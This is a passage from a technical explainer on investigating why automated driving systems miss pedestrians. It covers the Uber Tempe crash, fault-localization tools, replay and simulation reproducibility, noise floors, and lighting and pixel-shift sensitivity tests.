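Radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before it, starting with her shoes. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video, so the video alone is not good evidence that darkness hid her until it was too late.

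At the classification stage, the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB's account leaves the reason unclear. The NTSB first links the failure to the absence of a crosswalk, but later says the software could identify pedestrians and did not predict that they would cross outside a crosswalk. The later explanation accounts for an incorrect path prediction, but not for the failure to classify her as a pedestrian.

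The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and its "goal", the typical movement for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Each time the pedestrian's class changed, the software discarded her tracking history and lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

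Classifying her correctly would not have been enough by itself. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict that they would cross only from their measured speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. If it had briefly labelled her correctly and then changed the label, it would have lost the history it needed. Preserving the history might have helped, but the software would still have combined it with the assumption that a vehicle follows its lane. The NTSB does not report a test that changed only the rule for discarding history.

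Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or deceleration that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the danger remained and braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

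Under the second rule, removing the one-second delay alone would have produced an earlier alert and a gradual slowdown, because by 1.2 seconds before impact the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. Even without both rules, the car could have slowed by only about 3.6 metres per second (8 mph) in 1.2 seconds, calculated from the system's braking limits, because it was starting from no braking and the braking could build up only so fast. That might have made the impact less severe, but the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

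The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking probably would have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

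Uber ran the crash data through the September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, this version would have correctly classified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is a weak substitution test because it replaced too much at once. The new version kept tracking history, allowed for people crossing midblock and no longer held back braking, and it also contained other changes, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The result supports the changes as a whole but cannot show which ones were necessary.

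An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators had reported people crossing midblock, so the company could have anticipated the situation.

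So no single stage explains the outcome: classification, path prediction, the braking rules and the operator's supervision all contributed.

### How well automated tools find the fault

Researchers have automated parts of this search, mostly for whole driving systems in simulation. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye et al., 2024) replays an accident in a simulator, then changes the surroundings, for example by removing a truck or altering another car's speed, until it finds a small change that prevents the accident. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and provides a nearly identical drive without the accident.

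ROCAS then compares the messages that the modules sent in the two drives. It scores each pair from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and treats the small differences in the first few seconds as noise. It picks the module whose messages diverged first among those connected to the accident, then changes that module's settings until the accident no longer happens. The car must follow almost the same path up to the accident, because otherwise any setting that kept it parked would count as a solution.

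In one example, a car running LAV, an open research system, stops in a roundabout behind a red truck. Removing the truck prevents the stop. The braking network outputs a probability of about 0.2 that the car should brake, probably because the truck resembles a red light. The software brakes whenever this probability is above 0.1. Raising that threshold to 0.5 also prevents the stop, but raising the speed limit setting does not.

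Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, taken from earlier studies of LAV and Apollo. ROCAS found a setting responsible for the accident in 10 of the 12 types. Picking a module first cut the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average, which helps because Apollo has 1,114 of them. A search without that step found nothing in 12 hours. In the other two types, the cars lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid vehicles approaching from the side, so there was no setting to correct.

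These results are less informative about perception. ROCAS traced only four of the 12 types to the perception module, covering 14 of the 144 accidents, and it found a setting to change for two of them, the braking threshold in both cases. In one type, where the car stops for the wrong traffic light, the tool raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. That prevents the accident, but a car with that setting might also drive through a red light that the network recognised with a probability of 0.8. Feng and colleagues checked their new settings on 200 further cases and found higher success rates than before, but those cases were small variations on the original drives, so they may not include the situations in which a higher threshold is dangerous. The threshold also doesn't explain why the network reacted to a red truck. Feng and colleagues describe the tool as an aid to tuning settings and say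 that a person still has to work out why the accident happened.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool that uses large language models to analyse a recorded failure without rerunning it. When HINT finds a module behaving abnormally, it classifies the behaviour as one of four kinds: a source fault, which started the failure; a propagated effect, which is a later module's reaction to bad input; a compensatory response, which is meant to limit the effects of the fault; or an incidental anomaly, which is unrelated to the failure.

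In the dusk example, the low detector score could be the source fault, and the deleted track could be a propagated effect. Hard braking when the car detects an obstacle late would be a compensatory response. A brief GPS error in the same second might be incidental. A tool that flagged every abnormal output would report all four.

Once HINT has chosen a module, it compares what the design documents require with what the code does and ranks the suspicious parts. Zheng and colleagues tested it on Apollo with 63 faults they had inserted and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. HINT chose the right module for eight of the real bugs, and for seven its first five suggestions included the right C++ class. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same language model, did so for five. HINT succeeded on 42 of the 63 inserted faults, compared with 18 for Claude Code.

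HINT's advantage on real bugs is only two cases, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how often its first suggestion was right (two of nine in one table and four of nine in another). More importantly for a missed pedestrian, none of the 72 faults was in perception. Zheng and colleagues explain that adding perception would require reproducible failures with reliable annotations. HINT also depends on comparing code with its intended behaviour, so it won't explain a miss that comes from a network's weights.

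Counterfactual methods come closer to the substitution test. Shaw and colleagues describe one that uses simulation to find which module's output caused a driving violation and then isolates the message responsible. Zheng and colleagues name ADSDx (2025) as another counterfactual tool and object that such methods need repeated simulation and known correct outputs to substitute. To supply correct outputs for perception, someone has to mark where every relevant object really was.

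Han and colleagues' 2025 framework applies counterfactual reasoning to robot perception. An engineer can also use this reasoning without replacing any outputs, by predicting how each suspected fault would affect a set of checks and seeing which prediction matches the results. For example, a dirty lens should disturb the same part of the camera's image in frame after frame and leave the lidar unaffected. A timing fault should shift the camera's boxes relative to the lidar points, with larger shifts for fast-moving objects. If two faults would produce the same results, the engineer needs another check to distinguish them.

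The most widely tested of these tools assume that a single module caused the failure, which matters for the missed objects discussed here. Shaw and colleagues define fault localization as finding the smallest set of elements responsible for a failure, and that set can contain more than one. ROCAS narrows its search to the module that deviated first, so it cannot find a problem that requires changes in two modules. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that HINT assumes a single dominant faulty module and may oversimplify failures that spread across several. Their test set was unlikely to expose this weakness, because they made each faulty version by replacing one function or inserting one fault in a system that otherwise passed.

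The Tempe crash would be hard for both tools to diagnose. Uber's software discarded tracking history by design and did not account for people crossing midblock, so the crash looks more like the missing-feature cases on which ROCAS failed than like one caused by a badly chosen parameter value. HINT would have to identify the classifier, the path prediction or the braking rules as the source of the failure, and a team that repaired only that module would leave the other weaknesses in the car.

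## Reproducing the failure

A substitution test is informative only if engineers can make the miss happen again. If the pedestrian returns to the object list in a rerun with nothing changed, then her return after a change does not show that the change fixed the miss. Engineers therefore try to reproduce the miss before they test causes, and they measure how often it recurs.

### Four levels of reproduction

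Engineers can rerun one network on one saved input, replay the whole log, rebuild the scene in a simulator, or restage it on a road. Each later method reproduces more of the original event but relies more on approximations.

| Level | What engineers rerun | What a recurrence proves | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input tensor | The exact array of numbers that entered the network, on the same type of chip with the same compiled engine | The installed network gives this input too low a score | Camera, timing, fusion and tracker |
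| Log replay | The recorded sensor data, through the whole stack | The recorded data and the software are enough to lose the object | The camera's own behaviour, and any processor load or delay that the replay doesn't copy |
| Simulation | A virtual copy of the scene | The stack can fail in a scene like this one | Whatever the copy gets wrong |
| Physical re-enactment | A real car and a dummy in similar conditions | Real sensors and software can fail in these conditions | The exact light, people and traffic of the day |

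If the car saved the tensor, it makes sense to start with the tensor test because it takes the least effort. Suppose the pedestrian in the invented dusk case scores 0.33 every time, as she did in the car. The installed network and that input then fully account for the low score, and the engineers have established this without a simulator. They still have to find out why that input produces it.

A reproduced failure should match the log in its details as well as its outcome. If the replay computer is too slow and skips frames, the system may miss the pedestrian for a reason unrelated to the crash. Engineers can catch this by comparing the replay's scores, boxes and tracks with those the car recorded, frame by frame.

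### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much the output varies between runs when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Engineers need to know it before they interpret a replay. Suppose the dusk pedestrian scores 0.36 on replay, just above the threshold of 0.35. If repeated runs differ by up to 0.04, the replay may have reproduced the event correctly, with random variation moving her score across the threshold. If repeated runs never differ by more than 0.002, the replay must differ from the drive in some way the engineers haven't found yet.

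Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, give a good method for measuring how many of a model's decisions change for reasons other than quantization. They ran two language models that choose an answer from a fixed list on the same 2,400 questions under different conditions. They restarted the server, switched to another engine, changed the number of questions processed together, or swapped one kernel, a small program that does one kind of calculation on the chip. Then they counted flips, the questions on which two runs gave different answers. Between 0 and 0.92% of the answers flipped, depending on the condition and the model.

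Restarting one engine, which handled a single question at a time, changed nothing. Blagojevich and Sunderland started one build of another engine three times. The second and third runs differed on 4 answers, but each differed from the first on 22. A single repeat could therefore have understated the floor more than fivefold, so they advise repeating the test several times and reporting the largest difference between any two runs. The first run may have differed more partly because it compiled its program from scratch and worked through a longer list of questions.

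The figures come from language models on a single computer, so they don't carry over to detectors in cars, but the method does. A team could pick a few thousand recorded frames, including those around the miss, and run the saved engine on them at least five times, restarting the computer between runs. It would match the boxes across runs and record both the changes in score and the number of objects that crossed the threshold. A pedestrian whose score swings between 0.5 and 0.7 never crosses a threshold of 0.35, but the swing is a warning that objects with scores closer to the threshold might cross it.

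Engineers need to measure each source of variation separately. To compare two rebuilt engines, they need to know how much rebuilding alone changes the scores, because a noise floor measured only from restarts may be too low.

### Why a miss disappears on replay

When the replay differs from the drive by more than the noise floor, engineers look for something the replay did not reproduce. The stored images are a good place to start, since compressed video differs from what the network received.

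*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of such differences on phones. Five phones photographed the same pictures on a screen, and one network classified all the photos. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the pictures it was right about one phone's photo and wrong about another's. The network's confidence was low for most of these pictures, whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect from thin margins.

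To separate the causes, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos from two of the phones and processed them in different ways. Saving the photos at three JPEG quality settings made the network inconsistent on 7.6% of them. Using two different programs to convert the raw data into images made it inconsistent on 14%. When they loaded identical image files onto another set of five phones, only 0.64% of the results were inconsistent, and they traced this to differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files. With PNG files, which lose no detail, the phones agreed on every image.

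The network and the phones are now old, and the pictures showed bottles and bags, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The pattern is still a reason to check the image before attributing a failure to the chip.

**Exposure.** A camera sets its exposure automatically from the frames it has just captured. If engineers regenerate a picture from raw sensor readings, the image processor needs that frame's exposure time, gain and colour settings. With default settings, a dusk scene may come out brighter than it did in the car, which may raise the pedestrian's detection score.

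**Image preparation.** The replay program may also crop, shrink or scale images differently from the car's software. *ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes one such error, in which a network designed for pixel values from −1 to 1 receives values from 0 to 1. The input is effectively a washed-out picture, and accuracy drops, but the software reports no error. The paper's tool records the output of each processing step and network layer on the device, runs the same data through a reference program, and compares the two step by step. Engineers can compare the car and the replay in the same way, and look for the fault at the first step where they differ by more than the noise floor. Detailed logging took up to 3 milliseconds per frame in the paper's tests, so switching it on can alter the timing of the system being investigated.

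A replay that starts without the tracker's history may not reproduce the failure. If it begins when the detector loses a pedestrian, the tracker has no earlier track to continue, so the pedestrian disappears from the object list sooner than in the car. In other cases, a newly started tracker may avoid the failure because it lacks a bad track that had built up over the previous minute. Engineers can load the saved tracker state or start the replay early enough for its tracks to match the recorded ones before the miss.

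**Dropped frames.** A busy or hot computer may process a frame late or skip it. In *FALCON*, Que, Liu and Yao (2026) timed a standard image network over 100,000 frames on the Jetson Orin, a small NVIDIA computer used in robots and vehicles. The slowest frame took 4.4 times as long as the median frame in the worst run, and 1.1 times as long in the steadiest conditions they tried. They list heat, the operating system and competing programs among the usual causes of such delays.

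If the median frame took a hypothetical 40 milliseconds, a frame that took 4.4 times as long would need 176 milliseconds, too long for a system that must deliver a result every 100 milliseconds. When a frame is late, the system built by Que and colleagues republishes the previous output, adjusted for the car's movement and marked as old. They point out that this output cannot include a pedestrian who first became visible in the late frame. An idle computer in a cool office would process the same frame in time and detect the pedestrian. To reproduce the failure, engineers have to either drop the frames that the car dropped, which requires a log of them, or run the replay on the car's own computer under a similar load and temperature.

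**Message timing.** Suppose a tracker updates every 100 milliseconds, using whatever detections have arrived. A detection that takes 95 milliseconds is included in that update, but one that takes 105 is left for the next. A replay that delivers messages in the order the sensors captured the data can therefore produce different tracks from those in the car, where the messages arrived in another order. Engineers should replay messages at their recorded arrival times.

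**Order of addition.** Computers round after each floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because numbers that large are stored only to the nearest 8. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits large sums among many units, and if the order in which it combines their results varies, the last digits of a score can vary too. These differences are usually tiny and affect the outcome only when the margin is also very small.

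**Rebuilt engines.** The same calculation often has several kernels, which may add numbers in different orders. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a bug report about a program that timed several options at startup and kept the fastest, so separate launches could choose differently and produce different outputs. That doesn't fully explain the variation in their own tests, because the third start of their model did not exactly match either of the first two. A compiler for a car's processor could introduce similar differences if it also selects kernels by timing. Engineers should therefore replay the failure with the engine saved from the car, and treat an engine rebuilt from the same model file as a different program until they have compared the two.

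### How many replays are enough

If a miss occurs in a share p of replays, the chance that n independent replays all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, engineers need to bring that figure down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

replays. At p = 5% this gives 58.4, so they need 59. A miss that occurs in half of all replays takes only 5 runs, one that occurs in 20% takes 14, and one that occurs in 1% takes 299. Someone who runs a replay three times and reports that the failure can't be reproduced has ruled out very little: a miss with p = 20% would stay hidden in three runs about half the time.

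If n independent replays produce no misses, the same formula implies that the true rate is probably below about 3/n, since ln(0.05) is close to −3. The limit is about 3% after 100 clean replays and about 1% after 300. Blagojevich and Sunderland give a limit of 0.15% for 0 flips in 2,400 questions, which is higher than the 0.125% from 3/n because they used a two-sided 95% interval, for which the multiplier is about 3.7.

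Both rules assume independent runs, but replays often aren't independent. If the software is deterministic, 300 replays produce the same result 300 times and count as a single run. Suppose instead that the miss depends on which kernels the compiler chose, and only one engine build in twenty has the combination that causes it. A team that builds one engine and replays the log 59 times will most likely see no misses, and may wrongly conclude that the rate is below 5%. It would need 59 separate builds to support that claim. Engineers should therefore check that the scores vary between runs, and repeat whichever step causes the variation.

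Replaying a recording many times tests the software on only one scene, even if the runs are independent of each other. Every run contains the same pedestrian in the same coat, under the same streetlamp and at the same angle to the camera. Three hundred replays without a miss put an upper bound on how often the software misses her in that recording, on that setup. They provide almost no information about how often it misses pedestrians at dusk, which engineers can estimate only from many different drives. Counting each frame as a separate sample doesn't solve this problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

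### A case with public code

Outsiders can rarely replay a crash because they don't have the software, but the code for openpilot, the US company Comma's driver-assistance software, is public. In September 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Comma's devices, which owners add to ordinary cars. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*, the agency knows of five crashes in which the system was switched on or engaged, and three people died in two of them. The crashes involved stopped or slow-moving vehicles, which NHTSA believes the system may not have adequately detected or responded to.

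Replaying the drive could help show whether the vehicle failed to detect the stopped car or detected it but failed to respond. With the drive's video, the exact software version and the same type of device, an investigator could run the network again and look for the car in its output. If the car is there, with the right position and speed, the fault probably lies in a later stage.

Developers also use replay to check new software by comparing its outputs on recorded drives with stored outputs from an earlier version. This detects unintended changes, but not errors that both versions make. If both miss a stopped car, the outputs match and the test passes. A crash investigator therefore has to mark where the car really was and compare the output with that.

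Even with public code, the investigator needs the logs of the drive, including a record of whether the system was engaged or merely switched on. Carscoops reports that the device supports more than 325 car models, so a full reproduction would also need data from the car model involved.

### Rebuilding the scene in simulation

A simulator lets engineers change things they can't change in a recording, such as the car's braking or the pedestrian's path. They can assemble the scene from stock 3D models or reconstruct it from the car's recordings. Either way, they need to know whether the detector makes the same mistakes in the simulated scene as on the road, and published measurements give little reason to expect that it does.

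*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compared three detectors on real images and on renderings of the same views. The renderings came from neural radiance fields, networks that learn a scene from photographs and can then draw it from new viewpoints. The real images used in the comparison were left out of the reconstruction. The detectors' mAP fell by 24%, 48% and 58% on the renderings.

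They also calculated detection agreement, which is more useful for reproducing a particular miss. They treated the detections on real images as the correct answers for the drawn ones, then did the reverse, and averaged the two scores. The three detectors scored 76.6%, 55.4% and 46.3%, and agreement fell with distance. When the researchers moved the virtual camera two metres sideways, agreement for a version of the best detector retrained to cope with drawn images fell from 77.4% to 59.5%. Some of that drop might also have occurred with real photographs from the new position.

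Retraining the detectors on drawn images improved agreement, which is useful for general testing. But an investigator can't retrain the detector to reproduce a failure, because the retrained network is no longer the one that missed the pedestrian.

The study excluded scenes at night and in heavy rain because no method for rendering driving scenes could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. These are among the conditions in which engineers would most like to reproduce a missed detection.

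More recently, *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) recreated recorded daytime drives in a simulator with a detailed map of two South Korean districts, replacing each car, bus and truck with the most similar model in a library. Detectors trained on real images kept 47.5% to 57.6% of their mAP on the simulated ones. Using an image generator to make the simulated images more realistic raised this to between 58.7% and 69.2%. Lim and colleagues point out that the scores combine errors in how the simulated vehicles looked with errors in where they were placed. The corners of the simulated vehicles' boxes were on average more than half a metre from the real ones. The test did not include pedestrians.

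Lidar simulations have similar problems. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) studied roadside lidar and found that simulated cars were 15% shorter than real ones and returned half as many points. In another dataset, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on street clutter that the simulation left out. The paper recommends comparing object sizes and point counts with real data before adjusting the detector. An investigator can do this for a single pedestrian by comparing the number of lidar points she returns in the simulation with the number in the log.

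NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a drive of 10 to 20 seconds in about 1.5 seconds, compared with about 75 minutes for the company's earlier method. Across 140 scenes, five driving systems ranked in the same order with both methods. That supports using the faster method to choose between systems, but this test compared the reconstructions only with each other, and a ranking based on averages can stay the same even when individual scenes turn out differently.

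*Instant NuRec* approximates movement with straight lines between three moments, so it can't capture the motion of a walking pedestrian's limbs. It also estimates a colour correction for each camera to account for differences in exposure and white balance. Users can apply the correction or leave it out, so an engineer who suspects that exposure caused the detector to miss a pedestrian has to check whether it received corrected images.

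A detector may give the same answer on real and simulated images for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Siemens, 2025) compares the image features that decided the output. On 2,126 matched pairs of real and simulated images, this revealed differences that comparing outputs alone had missed. In a hypothetical case, a detector might miss a real pedestrian because of her dark coat and miss the simulated one because her legs look wrong. If an engineer then brightened the coat in the simulator, the detector would still miss her, and the engineer might wrongly rule out the coat as a cause of the real failure.

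Some researchers guard against simulator errors by using several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators. That rule reduces false alarms, but an investigator who applied it could discard the only simulation that reproduced the real failure. *SimFusion* (2026) compared a simple simulator with a more detailed one and found that they agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware, mostly ones that the system passed. Across the study, both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When only one produced a failure, it was more often the detailed one. Agreement doesn't prove that a failure is real either, because simulators can share a weakness such as unrealistic glare.

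Before changing anything in a reconstructed scene, engineers should replay it along the car's original path and compare the detector's scores with those in the log. For the dusk pedestrian, a good reconstruction would reproduce both the score of 0.38 and the drop to 0.33 in the next frame. If the detector misses her in every frame, including those in which it detected her during the real drive, the simulation has produced a different failure. Detectors lose so much accuracy on reconstructed scenes that few reconstructions are likely to pass this test for a pedestrian whose score was so close to the detection threshold.

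### Staging the scene again on a road

A physical re-enactment uses real light and a real lens, so it can include flare, reflections and dirt that simulators render poorly. Engineers can run the same car, or one with the same camera and software, on a closed road with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. Even visiting the site at the same time of day can help, as it did in Tempe.

The conditions of a failure are hard to match. To reproduce a suspected glare problem, engineers need the sun in the same place, but it follows nearly the same path across the sky on only two dates a year, equally long before and after a solstice. The next match may be months away. Clouds, wet asphalt and parked cars can also change how much light reaches the lens.

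A detector that fails in artificial rain may be reacting to something that natural rain doesn't produce. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare the artificial rain with real rain, and check whether perception gets worse in the same way in both, instead of relying on the rainfall figure set on the rain machine.

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compared simulated scenes with staged ones by recreating computer-generated scenes in a real vehicle, which produced 53 pairs of images. An AI system that describes the inside of the car gave matching results for 89% of the features compared. It often made mistakes in particular scenes, such as those with a belted driver in a black shirt, so a high overall agreement rate could mislead someone investigating a missed pedestrian in dark clothing. The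 study's camera was also pointed at people in their seats, a scene that is easier to stage than a street.

Restaging a scene cannot reproduce the random sensor noise in the original frame. Cidon and colleagues left a phone untouched and photographed a water bottle twice within a couple of seconds. The network labelled one photo correctly and called the other a bubble. If a network missed a pedestrian because of noise like this, it could still detect the pedestrian in a perfectly restaged scene, so engineers need to record many frames and count the misses.

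### When the miss does not come back

Even if no replay reproduces the failure, the car's recorded outputs may show the stage of processing at which the pedestrian disappeared from them.

Replays that don't reproduce the miss also narrow the search if the engineers know how much scores vary between identical runs. Suppose the pedestrian scored 0.33 in the car but between 0.59 and 0.61 in 59 replays. The random variation in those replays is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the engineers should look at what the replays left out, such as a late frame, lost image detail or a brief hardware fault. If the replay scores are instead between 0.34 and 0.37, the pedestrian was probably close to the detection threshold, and a very small difference could have caused the miss.

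Engineers can then add the missing conditions one at a time, such as compressing the image further, delaying a message or running the computer hot. If dropping the frame at 18:42:07.1 makes the system miss the pedestrian, a dropped frame would have been enough to cause the failure. To conclude that this is what happened, they need evidence that the car dropped that frame. If the car didn't log dropped frames, the explanation remains a possibility, and the team should change the logger to record them before the next incident.

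The report should describe the attempt precisely, because "could not reproduce" might mean one run on a laptop or 300 runs on the car's own computer. A useful entry would be: "There was no miss in 59 replays of the compressed video on the saved engine. Scores varied between runs. We did not record processor load or message arrival times." The entry mentions that scores varied because 59 replays with identical scores would count as one.

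The team may still change the software, for example because the log shows a low score and a thin margin. But replaying the drive can't show that the change fixed the failure, because the old software also detected the pedestrian in the replay.

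## Testing sensitivity to lighting and other nuisance variation

Once engineers can reproduce a miss, they can change the input and see how the score changes. If the score changes a lot under nuisance variation, such as different lighting or a shift of a pixel or two, the detector has a weakness. To change the lighting in a recorded image realistically, engineers need to know how the camera converted light into pixel values.

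### From light to pixel values

Each pixel of an image sensor converts the light it collects during the exposure into electrons. Doubling the exposure doubles the number of electrons, until the pixel saturates and can't register anything brighter. An amplifier then multiplies the reading by the gain. A higher gain brightens a dark image, but it also multiplies the noise already in the reading, so it does little to help detect a pedestrian who hardly stands out from the road.

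A single exposure often can't capture both a headlamp and an unlit pavement. Many car cameras therefore take a long and a short exposure and merge them into one high-dynamic-range image, using the short exposure wherever the long one saturated. If a pedestrian moves between the two exposures, her outline can appear doubled in the merged image.

Tone mapping then compresses the merged range into the levels of an ordinary image, often 256 of them. Suppose the brightest point in a scene measures 100,000 units, the road 100 and a pedestrian in front of it 112 (invented numbers). A proportional mapping puts both the road and the pedestrian at level 0, which makes them indistinguishable. A logarithmic curve, which turns equal brightness ratios into equal differences in level, puts the road at level 102 and the pedestrian two or three levels higher. Some cameras adapt the curve to each scene, so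 a headlamp at the edge of the image can change the pedestrian's pixels even if none of the headlamp's light reaches them.

### How darkness, glare, dirt and flicker weaken a target

Light arrives as separate photons, so a pixel's electron count varies randomly even under a steady lamp. For an average of N electrons, the standard deviation of this variation is √N. Reading out the pixel adds some read noise. The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) compares the difference between a target and its background with this noise:

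CNR = (T − B) / √(B + S + r²)

Here T, B and S are the numbers of electrons from the target, the background and stray light, and r is the read noise. The table uses illustrative numbers to apply the formula to one pixel with a read noise of 5 electrons and a pedestrian 12% brighter than the background.

| Scene | Background electrons | Difference | Stray light | Noise | CNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
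| Bright | 10,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 100.1 | 12 |
| Bright, with glare | 10,000 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 109.7 | 10.9 |
| Dark | 100 | 12 | 0 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Dark, with glare | 100 | 12 | 2,000 | 46.1 | 0.26 |

Stray light falls equally on the pedestrian and the road, so it adds noise without changing the difference in brightness between them. It lowers the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) by 9% in the bright scene and by about three quarters in the dark scene.

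A detector combines many pixels, which raises the effective CNR. Averaging 100 pixels with independent noise multiplies the CNR by 10, so the dark scene with glare would reach 2.6. A distant pedestrian covers fewer pixels, so the gain is smaller. Real glare also forms streaks and halos, which don't average out the way random noise does.

NHTSA says in its July 2026 letter to Tesla that exposure compensation may deal with light shining into a camera. A shorter exposure can keep the image from saturating, but it reduces the CNR further. Restoring the dark scene with glare to a CNR of 1.1 would take about 17 times the exposure, which would blur a walking pedestrian and might saturate the pixels.

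Merging exposures has a drawback too. Suppose the long exposure saturates at 10,000 electrons and the short one is a sixteenth as long. Just above the brightness where the long exposure saturates, the camera has to use the short exposure's reading of about 625 electrons, and the pedestrian's CNR drops from 12 to 2.9.

Dirt on the lens blocks some light from the scene and scatters light from lamps or the sun across the image. It is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as haze and may be hard to notice under an overcast sky. The same dirt can cause severe glare when a headlamp shines on it.

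Many LED lamps flicker too fast for people to notice. If a lamp is on for 1 millisecond in every 10, an exposure of 0.5 milliseconds that starts at a random moment has a 15% chance of catching any of its light. In the other frames, a working traffic light or brake lamp looks switched off, and a pedestrian lit only by such a lamp is unlit.

### Varying one factor at a time

In a one-factor sweep, engineers take the frames from the incident, change one property in steps, run the saved engine on each version, and plot the score against the property. They then find the value at which the curve crosses the score threshold.

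In the invented dusk case, the pedestrian's score fell from 0.38 at 18:42:07.0 to 0.33 a tenth of a second later, below the threshold of 0.35. The sweep starts from the earlier frame because software can imitate a shorter exposure but can't recover light the camera never collected. The engineer first passes the frame through the editing software without changing any settings. If this moves the score by more than the noise floor, the software itself is altering the image and the sweep would be misleading.

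| Exposure, as a share of the original | 100% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's score (invented) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The score reaches the threshold at 85% of the original exposure. This alone is weak evidence that exposure caused the failure, because the margin is only 0.03 and a team that tries twenty small edits will probably find several that push the score below the threshold. The team also needs to know how much each factor changed between the two frames. If the camera logged a drop in exposure from 8 to 6 milliseconds (75% of the original), the sweep predicts a score of 0.33, which matches the score the car recorded. If the exposure stayed at 8 milliseconds, something else lowered the score.

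To check whether this pedestrian was unusual, the engineer runs the same sweep on control scenes with, say, 40 other pedestrians of similar size whom the car did detect at dusk. If cutting the exposure to 75% also lowers their scores by about 0.05, the detector is generally sensitive to exposure, and this pedestrian's score was closer to the detection threshold to begin with. If their scores fall by only 0.01, something about her or her surroundings, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, made her detection more sensitive to exposure.

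Another useful control is to apply the same edit to frames of the empty road. If the score where the pedestrian stood rises just as much when nobody is there, the edit has made the detector more likely to report pedestrians in general, rather than making this one easier to distinguish from the background.

### Shifts of a pixel or two, and neighbouring frames

Moving an image one pixel to the right can change a detector's score for a pedestrian, because most detectors shrink the image in several steps, and some steps keep only every second value. For example, a thin bright line might appear in a row of pixels as 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 9, 0. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the same rule gives 0, 0, 0, and the line disappears. Real networks blend neighbouring values first, so an object rarely disappears this completely.

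To test for this, engineers can move the crop window by up to two pixels in each direction, which gives 25 versions of the frame without having to fill in missing pixels at the edges. Suppose the dusk pedestrian's scores range from 0.29 to 0.41 and reach the threshold in 14 of the 25 versions. Her exact position in the picture depended on where the car and camera happened to be, so the car had only about an even chance of detecting her in that frame.

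Testing a longer range of shifts can help identify the mechanism. Many detectors shrink the image by a total factor of 32. In a purely convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, a 32-pixel shift moves the image by one cell of the coarsest grid. If the score varies between shifts of 0 and 31 pixels and returns to its original value at 32, the shrinking steps are probably responsible.

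Neighbouring frames allow a similar test without editing. Tung and colleagues found that detectors often give different results on almost identical frames, so an engineer should plot the score for at least a second on either side of a miss. A score that hovers around the threshold throughout suggests a consistently thin margin, whereas a single sharp dip suggests a problem specific to that frame. A regular rise and fall could come from a flickering lamp.

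Engineers can turn such checks into metamorphic tests, which verify that a harmless change to the input does not change the output. DeepTest, published in 2018, applied this to networks that steer a car. It changed the brightness of road images or added fog, then checked that the steering angle stayed about the same. These tests don't need labels, so a team can run them on thousands of unlabelled frames. But a detector that misses the same pedestrian before and after the change passes the test. A person also has to check that the change is harmless, since no detector could find a pedestrian in a completely black image.

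### When the edit creates the failure

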